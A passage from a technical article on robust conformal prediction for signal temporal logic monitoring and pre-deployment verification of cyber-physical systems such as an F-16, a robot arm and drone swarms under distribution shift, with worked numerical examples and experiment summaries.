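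The score is the same as without a shift, ρ(x̂) − ρ(x), so the coverage theorem gives

Prob(ρ(X) ≥ ρ(X̂) − C̃) ≥ 1 − δ

for every deployment distribution within the budget. The result differs from the shift-free version only in that C̃ replaces C.

Suppose an aircraft's observed heights at steps 0 to 2 are 72, 66 and 63 feet, the predicted heights at steps 3 and 4 are 68 and 75, and the formula is "always[0, 4] height at least 60". The predicted robustness is 3. If C̃ is 2, the lower bound is 1, so the monitor certifies the run.

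The monitor subtracts the same 2 feet from every run, whether the aircraft is cruising or manoeuvring. Zhao and colleagues suggest a variant in which a second model ω estimates the size of the score from the observed states, and the engineer calibrates the ratio of the score to this estimate. The lower bound becomes ρ(x̂) − C̃ · ω(observed states), which is tighter in easy situations and looser in hard ones. The proof stays the same as long as ω is always positive and the engineer fits it on data not used for calibration. The guarantee still holds only on average across situations.

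### The state-level method

The direct method gives one number for the whole formula. The state-level method instead builds the bound from regions that should contain the future states:

1. For each future step τ, set a constant α_τ to the largest prediction error at that step in a separate set of runs, such as the training runs.
2. For each calibration run, compute the score: the maximum over τ of ‖x_τ − x̂_τ‖ / α_τ.
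3. Take C̃ as the pth smallest score.
4. In a new run, draw a ball of radius C̃ · α_τ around each predicted state x̂_τ.
5. For each predicate and future step, find the lowest value that h takes in the ball. For steps already observed, use the actual value of h.
6. Combine these values by the usual minimum and maximum rules for the formula.

A maximum is at most C̃ exactly when each of its terms is at most C̃, so the coverage theorem for this one score implies that all H future states lie in their balls at once with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, each value from step 5 is a valid lower bound on its predicate.

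The constants α_τ are included because predictions usually get worse further ahead. Without them, every ball would have the same radius, determined by the errors at the last few steps. Only the ratios between the constants affect the radii. If all the constants are too small by the same factor, as they may be when they come from the training runs, C̃ grows by that factor and the radii do not change.

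In the aircraft example, let α be 2 feet at step 3 and 3 feet at step 4, and let C̃ be 2. The radii are then 4 and 6 feet, so the lowest heights in the two balls are 64 and 69 feet. The margins over 60 feet are 12, 6 and 3 for the observed steps and 4 and 9 for the predicted ones. The lower bound on robustness is the smallest of these, 3.

### Why one maximum avoids splitting δ

The older state-level method splits δ over the H future steps. Under total variation, this requires ε < δ/H, because all of the shift might affect any one step. For δ = 0.2 and H = 200, ε must be below 0.001.

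This condition counts the shift H times. But a shift within the budget moves at most ε of probability in total, so it can raise the probability that some step fails by at most ε, not Hε. The maximum score treats "some state leaves its ball" as a single event, so it counts the shift once and the condition becomes ε < δ, as for any other score. The maximum also removes the older method's other source of slack, because a run with large errors at ten neighbouring steps counts as one failure instead of ten.

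Splitting the failure probability across steps can still work under a shift if the engineer accounts for the shift last. Under total variation, one can allow each of the H steps a failure probability of (δ − ε)/H in calibration conditions, add these up to δ − ε, and then add ε once for the shift. This requires only ε < δ, but it takes many more runs than using the maximum score. For δ = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and H = 200, finite radii require 1,333 calibration runs with splitting and 6 with the maximum score.

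### From predicates to formulas without negation

Step 6 is valid only if lower bounds on the predicates always combine into a lower bound on the formula. Negation violates this condition because it turns a lower bound into an upper bound. For example, if h is at least 4, the robustness of "not h ≥ 0" is at most −4.

Zhao and colleagues therefore require positive normal form, the negation-free form that the older method also uses. Converting a formula to this form means moving each negation inward until it applies to a single predicate. For example, "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "(not φ) or (not ψ)", and "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ". The predicate −h(x) ≥ 0 then replaces "not h(x) ≥ 0". The two differ only when h(x) = 0, and they have the same robustness. One requirement in the paper is that whenever a robot arm holds a box within 0.9 of a human inspector, the box's speed is at most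 0.6. Without the implication, the requirement is that at every step the box is at least 0.9 away or its speed is at most 0.6.

The rest of the proof is an induction over the formula. A minimum or a maximum never falls when one of its arguments rises. The robustness of a formula without negation consists only of minima and maxima of predicate values, so replacing each value by a lower bound cannot increase the result. The argument uses only these values and their bounds, so the worst points in different balls, or for different predicates in the same ball, need not belong to any trajectory the system could follow.

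Taking the worst case of each predicate separately makes the bound looser. Consider the formula "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 1", which is true for every number x and has robustness of at least 0.5 everywhere. If the predicted x is 0.5 and the radius is 1, the lowest value of each predicate is −0.5, reached at x = −0.5 for the first and x = 1.5 for the second. The larger of these two values is still −0.5, so the method fails to certify the formula. More calibration data would help only if the radius shrank. The same loss can occur with "eventually", which is an "or" over time steps. It does not occur with "and" or "always", because the lowest value of a minimum equals the minimum of the lowest values.

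### The predicate-level method

The predicate-level method skips the balls and calibrates the predicate values themselves. The score is the maximum, over all predicates and future steps, of

(h(x̂_τ) − h(x_τ)) / α,

where α is again the largest absolute error of that predicate at that step in separate data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predicate is at least h(x̂_τ) − C̃ · α at every future step, and the induction carries these bounds up to the formula.

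This tends to be tighter than the state-level method for two reasons. First, a large error in the state may hardly affect h. If a predicate depends only on height, errors in the aircraft's horizontal position do not affect it. Second, the score is one-sided, so it counts a predicate error only when the prediction was too optimistic, whereas the state-level score counts errors in every direction. For a single step with normally distributed errors centred on zero and δ = 0.2, the two-sided bound is 1.28 standard deviations and the one-sided bound is 0.84.

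### Tightness, explanation and cost

The direct method is usually the tightest, which can be partly proved. If the prediction overestimates each predicate by at most m ≥ 0, it overestimates the robustness of a negation-free formula by at most m. So when all the constants α equal 1, the direct score of a run is never larger than its predicate-level score, unless the predicate-level score is negative. If also no h changes faster than the state does, the predicate-level score is never larger than the state-level score. The thresholds C̃ then follow the same order.

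However, the direct bound can be lower in a particular run. In the aircraft example, the direct method gives 1 and the state-level method gives 3, although the state-level radii are two and three times the direct method's C̃. The height of 63 feet at step 2 determines both bounds, and the monitor has already observed it. The state-level method therefore uses this height unchanged, while the direct method still subtracts C̃. If the predicted height at step 3 were 62 instead of 68, the direct bound would be 0 and the state-level bound −2. An engineer who runs both methods cannot report the higher bound at the same δ, because either bound may fail and the combined failure probability can reach 2δ.

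The state-level and predicate-level methods also show which predicates may be violated and when. Zhao and colleagues (2025) call these methods "interpretable", meaning that they give lower bounds for every predicate at every future step, and that these bounds hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. In their example, the formula "always[0, 5] eventually[0, 3] (x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0)" has robustness −1 on a signal. An engineer cannot tell from this number alone why the formula fails, but can from the individual predicates, because x₁ is negative at steps 0 to 3 and so the "eventually" part fails at step 0. Since the bounds hold jointly, the engineer can look for the lowest one after seeing them all, without any correction.

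A negative lower bound means only that the predicate might fail, and a formula with an "or" can still hold even if one of its predicates is certain to fail. A positive lower bound for the negated formula is evidence that the run will violate the original formula. In the state-level method, the same balls work for both formulas at no extra risk. In the predicate-level method, the score does not count pessimistic errors, so the negated formula needs its own calibration.

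| | Direct | State-level | Predicate-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in calibration, besides sorting K scores | K evaluations of the formula on predicted and actual runs | K · H state errors | K · H errors for each predicate |
| Work for a new run, after prediction | one evaluation of the formula | one minimisation over a ball for each predicate and step, then one evaluation | one subtraction for each predicate and step, then one evaluation |
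| When the formula changes | recalibrate | keep C̃ if the horizon is no longer than before | keep C̃ if the predicates and steps are covered already |
| Locates the danger | no | yes | yes |

The minimisation is easy for linear predicates. If h(x) = a·x + b and the norm is Euclidean, the lowest value in a ball of radius r around x̂ is h(x̂) − r‖a‖. For distances to several obstacles, h is not convex and each minimisation can be slow. This is why the state-level method took about three seconds per run in a five-drone simulation, while the others took less than a tenth of a second. If a numerical solver stops at a local minimum that is not the global one, it returns too high a value and the proof no longer applies.

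In the row on changing formulas, the state-level method has a larger advantage than the papers emphasise. Its score does not involve the formula, so one calibration covers any number of formulas over the same steps, and all their bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The direct method needs a separate calibration for each formula, and a smaller δ for each if the bounds are to hold jointly.

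### Several agents and spatial operators

The 2025 paper extends the three methods to groups of agents, such as drone swarms, and to spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL). STREL adds operators over a graph whose nodes are the agents and whose edges are labeled with distances or communication times. For example, "somewhere[0, 6] φ" holds for an agent if it can reach some agent that satisfies φ along edges with a total length of at most 6. The robustness of the spatial operators is also computed from minima and maxima, taken along routes through the graph. The direct score is the error in the robustness of the whole STREL formula, and the other two scores take their maximum over agents as well as over time.

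The direct theorem carries over without difficulty. The theorem for the other two methods relies on the claim that higher predicate values imply higher robustness, which can fail when the length of an edge depends on the agents' positions, as it does in the paper's drone example. Suppose drone 1 flies at a height of 60 and drone 2 at 40, and the edge between them has a predicted length of 5.8 but an actual length of 6.2. Drone 1 must satisfy "somewhere[0, 6] height at most 50". The predicted robustness is 10 because drone 2 is in range, but the actual robustness is −10 because only drone 1 itself is in range. Both predicted heights were exact, so bounds on the predicates do not account for this error.

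The proof works if the edges are known in advance. For moving agents, one could repair the state-level method by also using the least favourable edge lengths that the balls allow, and the predicate-level method by including edge-length errors in its score.

### Certificates before deployment

Offline verification works as it does without a shift, with −ρ as the score and C̃ in place of C. The system passes if C̃ is negative.

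Passing depends only on how many calibration runs violate the formula. Let V be the number of the K runs with ρ ≤ 0. The pth smallest score is negative exactly when at least p runs have positive robustness, that is, when K − V ≥ p. Under total variation, p is (K+1)(1 − δ + ε) rounded up, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (V+1)/(K+1) + ε.

With K = 2,000 runs and V = 40 violations, the smallest δ that passes is 41/2,001 = 0.0205 without a shift and 0.0705 with ε = 0.05. For other f-divergences, the smallest δ is 1 − g((K−V)/(K+1)), where g is the worst-case coverage from the proof of the coverage theorem. The following values for K = 2,000 come from these formulas, not from a paper.

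| Violations in 2,000 runs | No shift | Total variation budget 0.05 | Kullback–Leibler budget 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 0.0205 | 0.0705 | 0.079 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.207 |

The two budgets describe shifts of different sizes, and they also change the bound differently from row to row. Total variation adds 0.05 in every row, so even a system that never fails in simulation cannot get a certified failure bound below 5%. A Kullback–Leibler budget adds less when failures are rare in simulation.

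The total variation column can be nearly reproduced without conformal prediction. A violation is an event, so its probability in deployment is at most its probability in the simulator plus ε. Adding ε to the observed rate of 40/2,000 gives 0.07, compared with 0.0705 from the conformal certificate. The two differ only by the "+1" in the numerator and denominator. Conformal prediction adds a bound on the robustness margin. If C̃ is −0.3, the certificate covers robustness of at least 0.3, not just above zero.

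The theorem applies to a δ that the engineer fixed before looking at the calibration runs. With δ = 0.02, the system passes if at most 39 of 2,000 runs violate the specification. If 40 do, raising δ to 0.0205 does not give a valid certificate, because a δ chosen from the calibration runs is only an estimate of the violation rate, and it is too low almost as often as too high. If the simulator's true violation rate is 2.25%, the smallest δ that passes is below the true rate in about 48% of calibration samples.

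A calibration-conditional bound lets the engineer choose δ from the data. If a procedure certifies any δ below the true violation rate in at most 5% of calibration samples, the smallest δ it certifies is also too low in at most 5% of samples. For 40 violations at 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the simple recipe described earlier certifies δ = 0.048. Lindemann and colleagues also give a recipe that is better for small δ, which adds √(2δ ln(1/β)/K) + 2 ln(1/β)/K to the quantile level and certifies 0.034. For a plain count of violations, the standard exact confidence limit for a binomial proportion is tighter still, at 0.026. Adding a total variation budget of 0.05 to this limit gives 0.076, so requiring 95% confidence raises the bound about half a percentage point above the marginal certificate.

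### Reachable sets before deployment

A certificate based on −ρ covers one formula and does not show where a trajectory may go. Hashemi and colleagues instead compute a set that contains the whole deployed trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the initial state always lies in a known region, and that a simulator is available but not its equations. (The notation below follows this article, not the paper, which uses ε for the failure probability.)

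The first step is to train a surrogate model, a neural network that maps an initial state to a complete predicted trajectory. With n state variables and H steps, its output has nH components. Existing tools for analysing neural networks can then compute a set that contains every trajectory the surrogate produces from the initial region. This set is useful only if the network does not magnify small differences in its input too much, so the training loss penalises such magnification.

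The real system is random and the surrogate is not, so the set has to grow. For a calibration run, let R_j be the absolute error of the surrogate in component j. The score is the weighted maximum

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_{nH}R_{nH}).

The weights play the same role as in the state-level method, except that here they multiply the errors. Robust conformal prediction gives a bound C̃ on this score, so with probability at least 1 − δ every component j of the deployed trajectory is within C̃/α_j of the surrogate's prediction. The prediction lies in the surrogate's set, so the method extends that set by C̃/α_j in each direction j, and the resulting inflated set contains the deployed trajectory with at least the same probability.

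The weights and the network come from the same training run. The size of the inflation depends on a high quantile of the score, while the usual squared-error loss minimises an average and can leave a few very large errors. The authors therefore add a trainable number q and a loss with two parts. With λ for the raised quantile level (1 − δ + ε under total variation, apart from the finite-sample correction), the first part is the sum over training runs i of

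λ · max(R_i − q, 0) + (1 − λ) · max(q − R_i, 0).

For each unit that q rises, the sum grows by 1 − λ for every score below q and shrinks by λ for every score above it. The sum is therefore smallest when a share λ of the scores lies below q, which makes q the required quantile. The second part, q · (1/α₁ + … + 1/α_{nH}), is the total amount of inflation. Minimising q alone would not work, because training could make q arbitrarily small by shrinking the weights towards zero.

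After training, the authors tighten the weights on another set of runs. They replace each 1/α_j with the largest value of R_j/R in that set, which never widens the inflation in any direction for a given C̃. They then compute C̃ from a fresh calibration sample, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the training or the tightening worked.

Using one maximum matters even more here than at runtime. An earlier method calibrated each component separately and divided δ among them. A 100-step trajectory of a quadcopter with 12 state variables has 1,200 components. At δ = 0.0001, Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 24 million calibration trajectories, while theirs needs about 10,000.

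To apply the set to a specification, the engineer can check that it does not touch an unsafe region at any step, or evaluate each predicate at its worst point in the set and combine the results as in the state-level method. One calibration then covers many formulas. The resulting bound is looser than the certificate based on −ρ, because the set for the surrogate may already be too large and the inflation applies the worst error at every point in it.

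The guarantee that trajectories stay in the tube also holds only on average over initial states drawn from their assumed distribution. The surrogate's set covers every initial state in the region, but the bound on the surrogate's error does not hold separately for each one. With δ = 0.05, the real system could always leave the tube when it starts in a part of the region that has a probability of 4%.

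### What a positive lower bound means

Both papers by Zhao and colleagues remark that if the lower bound ρ* on a run's robustness is positive, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ. This is easy to misread when applied to a monitor, because the probability in the theorem, as in its shift-free version, is over all runs, not just those the monitor declares safe.

The theorem still limits the violation rate among the runs declared safe. Suppose the monitor declares a run safe, so ρ* > 0, and the run then violates the formula, so ρ ≤ 0. Then ρ < ρ*, which means that the bound has failed. This happens with probability at most δ, so

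Prob(declared safe and violates) ≤ δ.

If s is the share of runs that the monitor declares safe, dividing both sides by s gives

Prob(violates, given declared safe) ≤ δ/s.

With δ = 0.2 and half of the runs declared safe, the violation rate among them can be as high as 0.4.

This can nearly happen even without a shift. Suppose half of all runs are in calm air, where the predicted robustness is always 1, and half are in turbulence, where it is always −1. The prediction is always exact in turbulence, but in calm air it is exact in only 64% of runs. In the other 36%, the actual robustness is −1, so the score is 2. Overall, 82% of scores are 0. With δ = 0.2 and 2,000 calibration runs, C is 0 in about 99% of calibration samples. The monitor then declares every calm run safe, and 36% of them violate the formula. Its lower bound is still valid in 82% of all runs, as the theorem requires, but every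 run where the bound fails is one the monitor declares safe.

To keep the share of violations among runs declared safe at or below η, an engineer needs δ ≤ ηs. Under total variation, the budget ε must also be smaller than δ. For η = 0.05 and s = 0.5, δ can be at most 0.025, so ε must be below 0.025. Lowering δ also raises C̃, so the monitor declares fewer runs safe and s falls, which requires an even smaller δ.

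Counting violations among the simulated runs that the monitor declares safe gives a more specific bound. Let a be the probability in the simulator that the monitor declares a run safe and the run violates the formula. In deployment this probability is at most a + ε, so the violation rate among runs declared safe is at most (a + ε)/s, where s is the share of deployment runs declared safe. The engineer can observe s without knowing how any run ends. If a = 0.01, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 12%, compared with 2% without a shift. The shift adds ε/s to the bound, so the bound is more sensitive to the shift when the monitor declares few runs safe.

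A certificate issued before deployment has a similar limitation, because its guarantee averages over calibration samples as the monitor's does over runs. The theorem limits the probability that the system passes and a new run then violates the formula. Suppose there is no shift, δ is fixed in advance at 0.0205, and the true violation rate is 2.25%. The system should not pass, but with 2,000 calibration runs it passes for about a quarter of calibration samples. Calibration-conditional bounds limit this kind of error directly, but they do not help with the monitor's problem because they still average over the observed states.

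The runtime theorems also concern a single time t. A monitor that issues a new verdict at every step has many chances to declare a bad run safe, and the probability that it does so at least once can exceed δ. The engineer can again use a maximum, defining the score as the largest normalised error over all the times at which the monitor will make a prediction. Each trajectory still has one score, so the coverage theorem applies unchanged, and the bounds at all those times hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues use a score of this form for controllers that replan as new observations arrive.

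## Proofs for shifts measured by displacement

Suppose the deployed aircraft in the F-16 example flies 1 foot lower than the simulated one at every step, with the same random noise of 3 feet. Every run then loses exactly 1 foot of robustness for "always height at least 60", which matters little if the margins are large. But under the noise model, the total variation between the distributions of whole trajectories is 0.91, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 5.9 nats. For an offset of 2 feet, the total variation is 0.999. A trajectory-level budget this large gives no useful bound.

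Without noise, any constant offset, however small, makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, as Qin, Hashemi and colleagues show in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023).

### Distances based on displacement

The alternative to an f-divergence is to pair simulated runs with deployed runs and measure how far apart the members of each pair are. A coupling is a joint distribution of a simulated run X₀ and a deployed run X in which X₀ has distribution D0 and X has distribution D. The displacement of a pair is the largest difference between the two states at any step:

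d(X₀, X) = max over τ of ‖X₀,τ − X_τ‖.

Three distances use this displacement, each with the coupling that makes it smallest:

- The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞(D0, D) is the smallest r for which some coupling has d(X₀, X) ≤ r with probability 1.
- The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁(D0, D) is the smallest possible average of d(X₀, X).
- The Lévy–Prokhorov distance at radius r, LP_r(D0, D), is the smallest possible probability that d(X₀, X) > r.

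For the constant offset of 1 foot, we can pair each simulated run with the same run lowered by 1 foot. Both Wasserstein distances are 1, and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance at radius 1 is zero.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is sensitive to rare events. If one deployed run in a million ends 500 feet from every simulated run, W∞ is at least 500 feet. The same event adds only a millionth to the Lévy–Prokhorov distance.

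Aolaritei and colleagues assume that LP_r(D0, D) ≤ ε, where r is the radius and ε is the shift budget. (They write ε for the radius and ρ for the budget, but here ρ is the robustness.) They prove that a shift satisfies this bound exactly when it can be built in two steps. First, every run moves by at most r, in a direction that may depend on the run. Then at most ε of the probability moves anywhere. The deployed system may therefore produce trajectories that are impossible in the simulator.

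The same shift satisfies the assumption for many pairs of r and ε. Take the F-16 experiment in which the noise rises from 3 to 3.5 feet. If we pair runs whose noise differs only by the factor 3.5/3, we get these upper limits for 106 steps:

| Radius r (feet) | Share ε of runs that move further |
|---|---|
| 0 (total variation) | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.007 |

Allowing each run to move by 2 feet reduces the share from 0.74, which is too large for a finite bound, to less than 0.01.

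### The corrected threshold

Assume for now that the budget applies to the scores, so that a simulated score and its deployed partner differ by more than r with probability at most ε. The deployed score can exceed a threshold C only if the simulated score exceeds C − r or the two scores differ by more than r. With F₀ for the distribution function of the calibration scores, coverage in deployment is therefore at least

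F₀(C − r) − ε.

Aolaritei and colleagues show that this bound cannot be improved. In the worst case, every score rises by r, and then a share ε of the probability moves from just below C to just above it.

To restore coverage of 1 − δ, the engineer takes the pth smallest calibration score, with p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉, and adds r:

C̃ = (pth smallest score) + r.

Averaging over calibration samples then works as it does for total variation. When r = 0, the threshold is the same as for total variation, and when ε = 0, it is the ordinary conformal threshold plus r. The paper's corollary uses a rank one higher than its theorem requires. *When Environments Shift* uses the same kind of correction in a planner.

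The budget ε must still be smaller than δ, and the minimum number of calibration runs depends only on δ and ε. The radius r requires no extra data but directly lowers the bound on robustness.

### From trajectories to robustness

The budget usually concerns trajectories, so we need to know how much a displacement can change the score. A predicate function h is L-Lipschitz if |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. (L stood for the formula length earlier.) A height or a distance to an obstacle has L = 1. If every predicate in a formula is L-Lipschitz, then

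|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For a predicate, the inequality is the Lipschitz condition at a single step. Negation changes the sign of both robustness values, so the size of their difference stays the same. If each argument of a minimum or maximum changes by at most some amount, the result changes by at most the same amount. This covers "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", and also "until", whose robustness consists of nested minima and maxima.

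Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, gives this induction for continuous time but leaves out the "until" operator. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) includes it. The Lipschitz constant is the largest among the predicates' constants and does not grow with the number of operators or time steps. This result depends on measuring displacement by its maximum over time steps. Under the Euclidean norm over the whole trajectory, a 1-foot offset at each of 106 steps would count as 10.3 feet.

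A trajectory-level budget of LP_r ≤ ε therefore becomes a budget of LP_{Lr} ≤ ε for the score −ρ. The pre-deployment certificate is the same except that Lr is added to the threshold. The system passes if at least p calibration runs have robustness above Lr, so any run with robustness of Lr or less counts as a violation.

Renganathan proves a related result without sampling. The probability of satisfying the formula changes by at most the probability that |ρ| ≤ Lr in the original system, plus the probability that a run moves by more than r. This is because a displacement can change whether a run satisfies the formula only if the run is close to the boundary or moves far.

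How a requirement is written affects L. "Distance at least 0.9" and "squared distance at least 0.81" are true for the same states, but the squared distance changes faster the further away the obstacle is. Units matter too. For the pole on a cart, a position error of 0.5 would exceed the certified margin of 0.113 even if the cart never came near its limit. Dividing each predicate by its largest expected change avoids this problem without changing the predicate's truth value.

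### An example with both corrections

Suppose an engineer calibrates "always height at least 60" on 999 simulated runs, with δ = 0.1. The simulated robustness is roughly normal, with a mean of 10 feet and a standard deviation of 4 feet. The engineer assumes that all but 3% of deployed runs stay within 2 feet of their simulated partners, so r = 2 and ε = 0.03. In this example, L = 1.

| Correction | Rank of the score | Lower bound on robustness (feet) |
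|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4.9 |
| Only ε = 0.03 | 930 | 4.1 |
| Only r = 2 | 900 | 2.9 |
| Both | 930 | 2.1 |

The bounds use the quantiles of the normal distribution, so bounds from an actual sample would vary a little. The system passes with both corrections. At most 69 of the 999 runs may have a robustness of 2 feet or less, and this distribution produces about 23.

If every deployed run is exactly 2 feet lower and nothing else changes, the bound of 2.9 feet is exact. f-divergences give worse bounds here, even when measured between the scores. The total variation is 0.197, which is above δ, so it gives no finite bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.125 nats, which gives a bound of about 1.0 foot.

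### When a predictor enters the score

The direct method's runtime score is ρ(x̂) − ρ(x), and x̂ contains states that a predictor computed from the observed ones. A displacement of the observed states also changes the prediction, so the engineer needs a Lipschitz constant G for the predictor. If the observed states move by at most r, the predicted states move by at most Gr, and the score changes by at most

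Lr · (1 + max(1, G)).

Even a simple predictor can have a large G. For example, suppose a predictor extends the line through the last two observed heights five steps ahead. If one height is 1 foot too high and the other 1 foot too low, the last prediction is off by 11 feet, so G is 11 and the score can change by up to 12 feet. With a constant offset of 1 foot, however, the predicted and actual robustness of "always height at least 60" both change by 1 foot, and the score does not change.

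For neural networks, a valid constant is often too large to be useful. Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of test images and report that a constant estimated from data gave a rather loose bound. They instead set the constant to 2 by hand, and coverage stayed valid in all their simulated shifts. Their theorem requires a constant that holds for every pair of inputs, so it does not cover this choice. An engineer with enough deployed runs can avoid the constant by bounding the displacement of the scores directly.

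### Correcting the level or the value

One can also treat the difference between a calibration sample and the distribution it comes from as a displacement. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to obtain a calibration-conditional guarantee with confidence 1 − β. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, for example by a = √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), as in the simple recipe earlier. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation keeps the level and adds a radius r_K to the quantile's value, so that the bound holds for every distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance r_K of the sample.

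The radius is harder to justify. If the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density is at least m throughout it, the choice

r_K = (1/m) · √(ln(2/β)/(2K))

gives the guarantee. Where the density is low, a small change in level corresponds to a large change in value. Conformal prediction depends only on the density near the quantile, while r_K has to allow for the lowest density anywhere. The certified radius therefore gives the larger correction in large samples, and m is rarely known. Engineers usually tune the radius instead and lose the guarantee.

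A tuned radius can work well even where the formula for r_K gives no certified radius. Normal scores are one such case, because their density has no positive lower bound. With δ = 0.1, β = 0.05 and K = 1,000, their true quantile is 1.28. The simple conformal recipe gave 1.55 on average, and a tuned radius gave 1.40.

Under a shift, both approaches add the same terms for the shift to their own corrections:

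| Assumed limit on the scores | Conformal threshold | Wasserstein threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W∞ ≤ r | quantile at 1 − δ + a, plus r | quantile at 1 − δ, plus r_K + r |
| LP_r ≤ ε | quantile at 1 − δ + ε + a, plus r | quantile at 1 − δ + ε, plus r_K + r |

In the altitude example, requiring 95% confidence gives a = 0.039 and lowers the conformal bound from 2.1 to about 0.5 feet. Most of this drop comes from using the simple recipe. The proof also works with the exact binomial recipe at failure probability δ − ε, which gives about 1.7 feet.

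Long and colleagues tested the thresholds on driving data from the public nuScenes dataset. A model predicted each vehicle's position 6 seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading, and the score was the error in metres. They calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning vehicles, with δ = β = 0.1 and K = 1,000. The last two columns give the share of 1,000 calibration samples whose threshold covered at least 90% of test vehicles, and the average threshold.

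| Method | Budget | Mean coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Threshold (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for shift | none | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 |
| Conformal, W∞ | r = 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 |
| Wasserstein, W∞ | r = 8 m | 92.3% | 99.1% | 31.5 |
| Marginal method of Aolaritei and colleagues | r = 5 m, ε = 0.05 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 |
| Conformal, Lévy–Prokhorov | r = 5 m, ε = 0.05 | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 |
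| Wasserstein, Lévy–Prokhorov | r = 5 m, ε = 0.05 | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 |

The budget of 8 metres was too small for the theorem to apply. For single numbers, W∞ is the largest gap between equal quantiles of the two distributions, and the 90% quantile alone rose by 9.5 metres, from 20.2 to 29.7. The conformal threshold still reached its target because the correction for confidence added almost 3 metres, so the result does not confirm the method's guarantee.

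On images, the value correction was less useful. The experiment used an image classifier calibrated on clean photographs and tested on blurred ones, with scores between 0 and 1. For the mildest motion blur, the conformal Lévy–Prokhorov threshold reached 90% coverage in all 200 calibration samples, with a median of 6.8 possible labels out of 1,000. The Wasserstein version pushed the threshold above 1 in 34% of samples, admitting every label. The budget was chosen so that the marginal method would reach its target at the mildest blur. The results therefore show how the methods perform with a suitable budget, but not whether an engineer could have found that budget in advance. Like the classifier's scores, robustness can have an upper limit, and if Lr reaches that limit, no system can pass.

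### A limit on the average displacement

The 1-Wasserstein distance limits only the average displacement, so it tolerates a few large movements. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use it to bound the coverage gap, which is the difference between a threshold's coverage in calibration and in deployment. If the density of the calibration scores is at most M, the gap is at most

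√(2M · W₁).

For distributions of single numbers, W₁ is the area between the two distribution functions. If the functions differ by g at the threshold and the calibration function has a slope of at most M, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of at most M on one side of the threshold. The area between them is then at least that of a triangle with height g and base g/M, so W₁ ≥ g²/(2M).

The bound can be very loose. For the 2-foot offset in the altitude example, it allows a gap of 63 percentage points, while the actual gap is 12. Converting a W₁ budget to a Lévy–Prokhorov budget makes it more useful. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction W₁/r of the runs move by more than r. With an average displacement of 0.1 feet and r = 2 feet, ε is 0.05 and the lower bound on robustness is about 1.4 feet. The square-root formula gives no finite bound in this case because it allows a gap of 14 points,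 which is more than δ.

Xu and colleagues argue that total variation is a poor guide to the coverage gap because it ignores where the score distributions differ. On six regression datasets, they measured how well W₁ and total variation each ranked test sets by average coverage gap. The rank correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 for W₁ and from 0.37 to 0.88 for total variation, and W₁ did better on five of the six datasets. They averaged the gap over coverage targets from 10% to 90%, whereas a safety certificate depends on one high quantile.

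They also separate changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, and train the predictor to make the score less sensitive to the second kind of change. Coverage gaps fell to 3.2%, and prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. But the training only reduces the gap, so it does not replace a guarantee that holds for every shift within a budget.

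### Which distance suits which change

| Change between simulator and deployed system | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Constant offset, or a slightly different mass under stable control | ∞-Wasserstein |
| Rare fault that the simulator never produces | Total variation |
| Small errors in every run together with rare faults | Lévy–Prokhorov |
| Moderate changes in how often familiar conditions occur | Kullback–Leibler or total variation |

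Displacement does not help when only the frequency of conditions changes. Suppose turbulence occurs in 10% of simulated runs and 15% of deployed runs. Any coupling must pair some calm runs with turbulent ones, so W∞ is as large as the difference between the two kinds of flight. The total variation distance, however, is only 0.05. For δ = 0.1, correcting for it raises the quantile level to 95%, while correcting for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.012 nats raises the level to 94%.

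A small physical error can also cause a large displacement. If a slight steering error makes a car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, the two trajectories are far apart for several seconds, so such runs belong in ε. A delay moves a trajectory by at most the delay times the speed. A delay of 0.1 seconds therefore matters little for an aircraft climbing at 20 feet per second, since it climbs only 2 feet in that time. But if a state variable jumps, as when a gripper closes, even a delay of one time step causes a displacement as large as the jump.

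## Simulation experiments on coverage and conservatism

The experimental evidence for the robust STL methods comes mainly from simulations of an F-16 aircraft, a robot arm and a drone swarm. In each case, Zhao and colleagues changed one part of the simulation, calibrated on runs from before the change and tested on runs from after it. They estimated total variation budgets for the scores from samples of both kinds of run. Their main measure is empirical coverage, the share of test runs whose actual robustness is at least the computed lower bound.

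### Noisier heights for an F-16

In the F-16 example from Zhao and colleagues (2023), the noise on the height rises from 3 to 3.5 feet. A recurrent neural network trained on 500 runs observes the heights up to step 100 and predicts the remaining five steps needed to evaluate "always height at least 60". The target coverage is 80% (δ = 0.2), with K = 2,000 and ε = 0.142. Each of the 50 repetitions used a new calibration sample and 100 new test runs.

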